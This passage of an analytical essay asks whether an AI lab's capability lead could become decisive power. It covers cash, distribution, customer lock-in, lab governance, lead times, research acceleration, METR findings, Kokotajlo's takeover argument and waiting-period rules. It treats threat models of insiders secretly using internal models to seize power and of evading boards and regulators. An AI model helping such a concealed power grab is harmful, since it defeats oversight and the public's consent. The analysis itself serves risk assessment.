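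The small private cluster in the earlier examples would cost $260 million a year, so 1% of the $264 billion would pay for it for ten years. Money is therefore hardly a bottleneck if Anthropic itself wants a cluster of that size. A few insiders acting secretly would still have to get a $2.6 billion expense past the finance staff and the auditors.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $75 billion on 20 November, roughly as much as the Gates Foundation's endowment. Grants on that scale could win a lot of goodwill, though the fund can't legally buy votes with them.

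### How distribution works

Distribution lets a company put a new capability to work quickly because customers don't have to find it, install it or decide whether to trust an unfamiliar company. Google started showing AI-written summaries above its search results to Americans in May 2024, and by October they were reaching more than a billion people a month worldwide, none of whom had to sign up. ChatGPT, an unusually successful new product, took almost three years to reach 800 million weekly users.

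Suppose one person in 20 would use a new capability. A company with a billion users can get it to 50 million people by switching it on. A startup with 10,000 users that grows by 20% every week would need about 47 weeks to reach the same number, and its rivals might have caught up by then.

Selling to businesses works in a similar way. A customer's software sends requests to a named model, and the customer pays for each use. When the lab releases a stronger model, the customer's engineers can often switch to it by changing one setting, and the lab earns money from it the same day. The customer has already done the slow parts, such as checking the lab's security, signing a contract and connecting its data. With coding tools, the model also has permission to edit the customer's software, so a better model can start fixing and extending real systems as soon as the customer selects it.

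Distribution helps only with capabilities that people can use through a screen or a software connection. Having three billion users would not help Meta build a factory or get a drug through clinical trials. Distribution also requires releasing the capability, at least inside a product, which gives rivals and regulators a chance to see it.

A large audience can provide political influence too, even if the effect on each person is tiny. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues, some of whom worked at Facebook, estimated in 2012 that this produced about 340,000 extra votes, or roughly one for every 180 people who saw it. Getting people to vote is probably easier than changing whom they vote for, but a company with a much more persuasive AI could tailor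 a message to each of the users it already has.

### How much customers depend on the labs

Judging by its contracts, most of Anthropic's customers could leave easily. Kahn reports that about 80% of the money it took in during the first half of 2026 ($13.1 billion of $16.28 billion) came from businesses that pay by usage. Many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, only about two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts with minimum spending commitments.

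So far, customers have mostly increased their use. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% as of 30 September, according to Rijo, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. About 250 customers had each spent over $10 million in 12 months. Many customers clearly rely on Claude, judging by how often its usage limits disrupt their work.

Customers who rely on a product may still be able to replace it. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so competition still seems to hold its prices down. Meta's users may be harder to lure away than Anthropic's, because people can't leave WhatsApp without losing touch with some of their contacts, while a company that switches to another AI model loses some convenience and has to test everything again.

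How much a customer depends on an AI company also varies with the job the AI does. If Claude wrote a bank's payment software, the software keeps running after the bank cancels its subscription. If Claude has to approve each payment, canceling stops the payments until engineers connect another model. Even when the software runs by itself, the bank can become dependent over time if its engineers no longer understand the code and need an AI to maintain it. They could use a competitor's AI if it is good enough.

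A company's threat to cut customers off is therefore weak while several companies sell comparable models. It would be much stronger if one company's model did essential work that no other model could do. But customers can't depend on a model they have never used, so the company would first have to release its best model, or at least sell the work it does.

### Who can direct these assets

Anthropic has divided formal control between its founders and a trust. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to profits. Zinner explains that these matters include electing three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four with a separate share that also has no right to profits. The trustees are meant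 to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

No founder can use the Class F share alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It disappears after fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Until then, issuing new stock can't reduce its voting power. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), so the founders could pay for a $75 billion acquisition with new shares worth 5% of the company and keep their majority.

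The trust can change who supervises Anthropic's executives but doesn't supervise them itself. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. If executives misused an internal model, the trust's directors would have to learn of it before they could act. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

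A single vacancy on the board can also matter. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the listing. The six remaining directors could therefore split evenly between those the trust had chosen and the rest, and the chief executive could break ties.

The other companies are a mixture of one-person control and more complicated arrangements:

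| | Who holds formal control | Can one person outvote everyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes (2025) | yes |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 79% of the votes before the company bought xAI and went public | yes |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half of the votes between them (2025) | no |
| OpenAI | a nonprofit foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors of the business (October 2025) | no |
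| Anthropic | the founders' company and the trust (November 2026) | no |

Zuckerberg and Musk also run their companies day to day, whereas Page and Brin employ Sundar Pichai to run theirs. OpenAI's foundation is a weaker check than it looks, because nearly the same people, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, sit on its board and on the board of the business it oversees. The foundation's safety committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but that power is much less useful against a model that OpenAI never plans to release.

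Voting control is a poor guide to who could misuse a model next week. A chief executive with few votes can give engineers orders until the board finds out, and firing the executive may not work. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and he returned as chief executive within days. Votes matter more for large projects carried out openly over years, because whoever controls them can replace directors who object.

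### Authority, force and consent

None of the five companies has the lawful authority to tax people, arrest them or make rules that bind everyone. None has an army, and nobody elected any of them to govern.

SpaceX comes closest to exercising a power that normally belongs to states. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In June 2025, when President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to carry its astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX and the government depended heavily on each other, so Musk could bargain with officials but could not command them.

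Reaching people doesn't secure their consent either. In December 2015 Facebook urged its users in India, one of its largest markets, to support Free Basics, a service that offered free access to a few websites, including Facebook. Millions sent messages to the telecoms regulator, but opponents campaigned too, and in February 2016 the regulator banned the kind of pricing Free Basics depended on. Facebook then withdrew the service from India.

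The skeptical case is therefore much weaker against a large integrated company than against a lab with only a model, at least for revenue and market dominance. In the production function with r = −1, a company with 1,000 times the thinking and one unit of everything else has an output of about 2. With ten units of everything else, its output is about 20. Alphabet already has chips, customers, cash and cloud services, and could use a capability edge across all of them within weeks. Its position also gives it some political influence. But more of what these companies own wouldn't give them the soldiers or officials they would need to control a state.

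A small group inside such a company gets much less from the company's assets if it has to hide what it is doing, because the staff who operate each asset could notice. What happened at Twitter, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, shows how quickly an owner can redirect distribution and how hard this is to hide. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had engineers change the system to show his posts to far more people, because he was annoyed that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than one by President Biden. About 80 people worked on the problem, the change took roughly a day, and the story was public a day later.

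Musk, though, could order the change openly because he owned the company. Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta. Both men can use their company's whole distribution to carry out a decision that a group of insiders at Anthropic or OpenAI would have to hide from their own board. Rules aimed only at secret plots wouldn't cover such a decision, since the staff, the directors and the public might all know about it and still have no right to stop it.

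## Would a lead last long enough to be used?

Owning chips, customers and cash shortens the time a company needs to turn better AI into power, but rivals may still catch up first. An edge gives lasting power in either of two cases:

1. The conversion time is shorter than the lead time, and what the company gains outlasts the lead.
2. The company's early gains extend the lead, so that it has longer to finish.

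OpenAI's GPT-4 lead lasted about a year, and many of the customers it brought in stayed after it ended. A company that wants to build something that takes longer than a customer base probably needs its lead to grow.

### How far apart the labs are

The leading labs' public models are weeks or months apart in capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests into a single scale. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about six weeks before Gemini's general release.

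Open-weight models are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a similar index to find when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity, a skill that matters more than average for a power grab.

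All these figures describe publicly available models. If a lab uses a model for two months before releasing it, an open-weight model that trails the public version by three months trails the lab by five. The gap between two labs' internal models is harder to estimate, because each lab may have a better model that it hasn't disclosed.

### What fits into a few months

The times in this table come from the earlier examples. The last column is a rough judgment.

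| Form of power | Time needed | Does it fit into a lead of three to six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading profits | days to the first income | yes, though large profits need a lot of starting capital |
| Selling a new capability to existing customers | days to weeks | yes |
| Selling a new software product | one to six months to the first income | often |
| A small private cluster of chips | three to twelve months | sometimes |
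| A robot or car factory | six months to more than two years | rarely |
| Weapons in large numbers | years | no |
| Control of a state | days for a coup, but years to replace soldiers with loyal machines | no, unless the machines or willing officers are already in place |

A company doesn't lose everything if rivals catch up before it has finished using its lead. A half-built factory is still worth finishing, and money from early sales can pay for the next model. People partway through taking over a state are in a much worse position, because opponents with equally good AI can investigate and resist them, and they can still go to prison.

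### Four months at five times the pace

How much better the leader's AI is depends on the pace of progress as well as the lead time:

capability gap = rate of progress × lead time

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead equals about 5 points. If progress were five times as fast, the same lead would equal about 23 points, or 20 months of progress at the old rate.

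A bigger capability gap doesn't necessarily give the leader more time. Suppose research at the leading lab suddenly becomes five times as fast, and the same happens at a rival four months later. The rival is then 23 points behind, but at its new speed it needs only four months to reach the leader's current level. Without the speedup, it would need 20 months to reach that level. So a leader gains much more time if it can speed up in a way that its rivals can't copy.

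A short lead might still be enough if the AI could do in weeks what used to take years, but index points can't show whether it could. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has evenly spaced units, so a score can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. For example, METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026) points out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 23-point gap could therefore be a modest improvement or the difference between helping a company's staff and replacing them.

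Benchmarks may also exaggerate what a model can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from index scores with data from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The index also leaves out how many copies of its AI a company can run, and its customers, factories and allies in government. A company would not receive a turbine sooner or gain an officer's support for a coup because of a 23-point lead.

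### Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

A developer could extend its lead if each of its models helped build the next before rivals caught up. Chips take years to add in large numbers, so a very fast acceleration would have to come mainly from better software on roughly the same hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year, while the compute available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the amount of AI research work grow 25-fold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, growth would be limited to tenfold, and even that would require researchers to keep finding efficiency improvements at the same rate.

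Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Suppose that every doubling of the total research done so far produces k doublings of software efficiency. Each new doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/k) times as much research as the last one. But if AI does the research, it also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/k) ÷ 2

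If k is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. If the first takes four months, ten doublings take about 25 months when k = 1.2, 40 months when k = 1 and 98 months when k = 0.8. Forethought's central estimate of k in 2025 was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the data are consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown.

This calculation leaves out the compute that AI researchers need for experiments, which could become the bottleneck. Most estimates find that labor is a poor substitute for capital. If thinking is an equally poor substitute for compute in AI research, unlimited thinking would speed up research by a factor of about 1.4 to 5 at most.

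Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in 2025 that those estimates are a poor guide to AI research. Clever researchers can design smaller experiments and learn more from each one, and every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. The largest training runs had also grown so quickly that labs could run fewer experiments at full scale, yet their algorithms had kept improving. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling than in manufacturing, but they don't show how high it is.

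Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the ceiling directly in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute equally, they found an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of about 2.6, which implies no ceiling. When they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would be nearly useless without extra compute. The answer depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough, which can't be determined from four companies' data.

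Davidson and Tom Houlden allowed for diminishing returns and compute shortages in a 2025 forecast of what would happen once AI can fully replace human AI researchers. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They based these odds on their own judgment about the inputs.

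### What METR found in November

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

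The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, so outsiders may notice this kind of change late.

Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the evidence doesn't show how far research could accelerate on fixed compute, because Anthropic's compute was still growing. Mowshowitz emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That is a serious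 finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

METR's tests of public models, published two weeks later, gave more mixed results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. The models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimization. They did much worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People were also better than the models at judging philosophical arguments. Choosing what to work on requires similar judgment, so this weakness could limit how far research speeds up, though nobody knows how long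 it will last.

A lead depends mostly on whether one lab speeds up more than its competitors. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress at 1.4 times the old rate. If Anthropic kept improving at 1.9 times the old rate and its rivals at 1.4 times, each year it would gain on them by what used to be six months of progress, which would take them about four months at their new pace. METR thinks the difference might come partly from how it measured the models, and Anthropic's best public model only matched OpenAI's in October. So there is good evidence that AI is accelerating research, but little evidence that any one lab is pulling far ahead of the others.

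### Kokotajlo's case for a gradual takeover

A company might not need an explosion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered a gradual, or "soft", takeoff, in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would then be able to dominate everyone else:

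1. At several points in the past 300 years, a country with a 30-year technological lead could have defeated the rest of the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
2. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years is worth just as much.
3. One project could keep such a lead because it can use everyone's public discoveries while hiding its own. Investors can support it for years without profits, and leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research. (The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.)

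In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a serious mistake in the argument that one project could keep its lead. The mistake was to confuse a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone gets ideas ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that public research produces 90 useful ideas a year and the leader finds another 10 that it keeps secret. If the leader is 270 ideas ahead, a rival that relies on public research needs three years to reach the leader's current position. If all research then becomes ten times as fast, the rival gets 900 ideas a year, and the leader's three-year lead shrinks to less than four months. The leader now adds 100 secret ideas a year, but after three years at that rate its lead is still only about eight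 months.

A leader that produces more of the ideas itself does much better. If 30 of every 100 ideas are its own secrets, a three-year lead still shrinks to less than four months at first, but it recovers to about 19 months after three years. If nobody shares anything, the lead in time stays constant. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

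In the revised view, one project is unlikely to dominate if takeoff is gradual and spread across many projects. But Kokotajlo thinks a company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which suggests that no lab was near 30% then, though compute is only a rough guide to research.

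A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on how far ahead a lab is in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. That seems right for hacking, where a better idea can work the same day, but it is mostly wrong for anything that involves construction or human institutions. A lab that has ideas ten times as fast still waits two years for a factory, and its rivals keep learning in the meantime. Because of these bottlenecks, the mistake weakens the original argument even more than Kokotajlo's model suggests.

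The naval analogy is also weak because a country with a 30-year lead had the ships, shipyards and trained crews, whereas an AI lab might have only the designs. Kokotajlo later answered that a corporation wouldn't need to fight the US government if it could take it over through AI-enhanced lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. But the company would still have to win over enough officials before anyone understood what it was doing.

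### OpenAI's private use of Astra

There is now some direct evidence of a lab using a private lead. On 5 September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its general release (quoted in Liberty 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months and would ship them at its DevDay conference instead of in mid-2027.

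Six months is longer than the gap between the leading labs' public models, so this would be a large advantage if it applied to important products. But Sottiaux didn't say which plans had moved, and he had an interest in praising a model that OpenAI had just started selling. Competitors may also have gained time from their own private models. Still, OpenAI seems to have gained much more from using Astra in private than it did from GPT-4, as expected of a model that can do more of the staff's work.

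Shipping software sooner is one of the quickest ways to use an edge, and it mainly brings in revenue. Astra may also have helped OpenAI get more out of its hardware. Liberty reports that Codex, running on Astra, wrote code for OpenAI's new Jalapeño chip, and that this code ran selected parts of AI models 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. For those parts, the speedup is like having 50% to 80% more chips without waiting for a factory to make them.

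Releasing Astra didn't end OpenAI's private edge either. Three days after Sottiaux's post, when customers were just starting to use Astra, OpenAI announced that a "significantly more capable" next-generation model had solved a famous problem about fluid flow. Liberty asks whether such a lead compounds faster than it spreads. By late October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the same index score as Astra, so whatever OpenAI gained had not yet produced a growing lead in public models.

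### How a waiting period would change the comparison

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that labs wait before using a new model to help develop a stronger one, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose two labs are four months apart and each builds a new generation of AI every four months, so the leader is one generation ahead. If both must wait 90 days each time, a generation takes about seven months, and the same four-month lead is only a little over half a generation.

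So the wait would reduce the capability gap without necessarily changing the lead time. It would also give governments and other slow institutions more time to respond to each generation. But it would have to apply to everyone. If only American labs had to wait 90 days, the delay to a single generation would nearly equal the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December.

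A wait alone wouldn't stop a lab from using its new model for trading, lobbying or hacking in the meantime. Patel would therefore also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days before the lab may use it to build a successor. Rivals, customers and officials would then have much the same AI before it could extend the lab's lead. If a lab objects that a model is too dangerous to release, Patel replies that letting it build the next one is even more dangerous.

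Patel accepts that released models might refuse to help with frontier AI research, so the lab would keep its research edge after the 90 days. The rule also wouldn't stop insiders who kept a model private and used it only to gain money or power, since they wouldn't be building a successor. Cotra's rule that labs must sell any model they use internally would cover them, if outsiders could enforce it.
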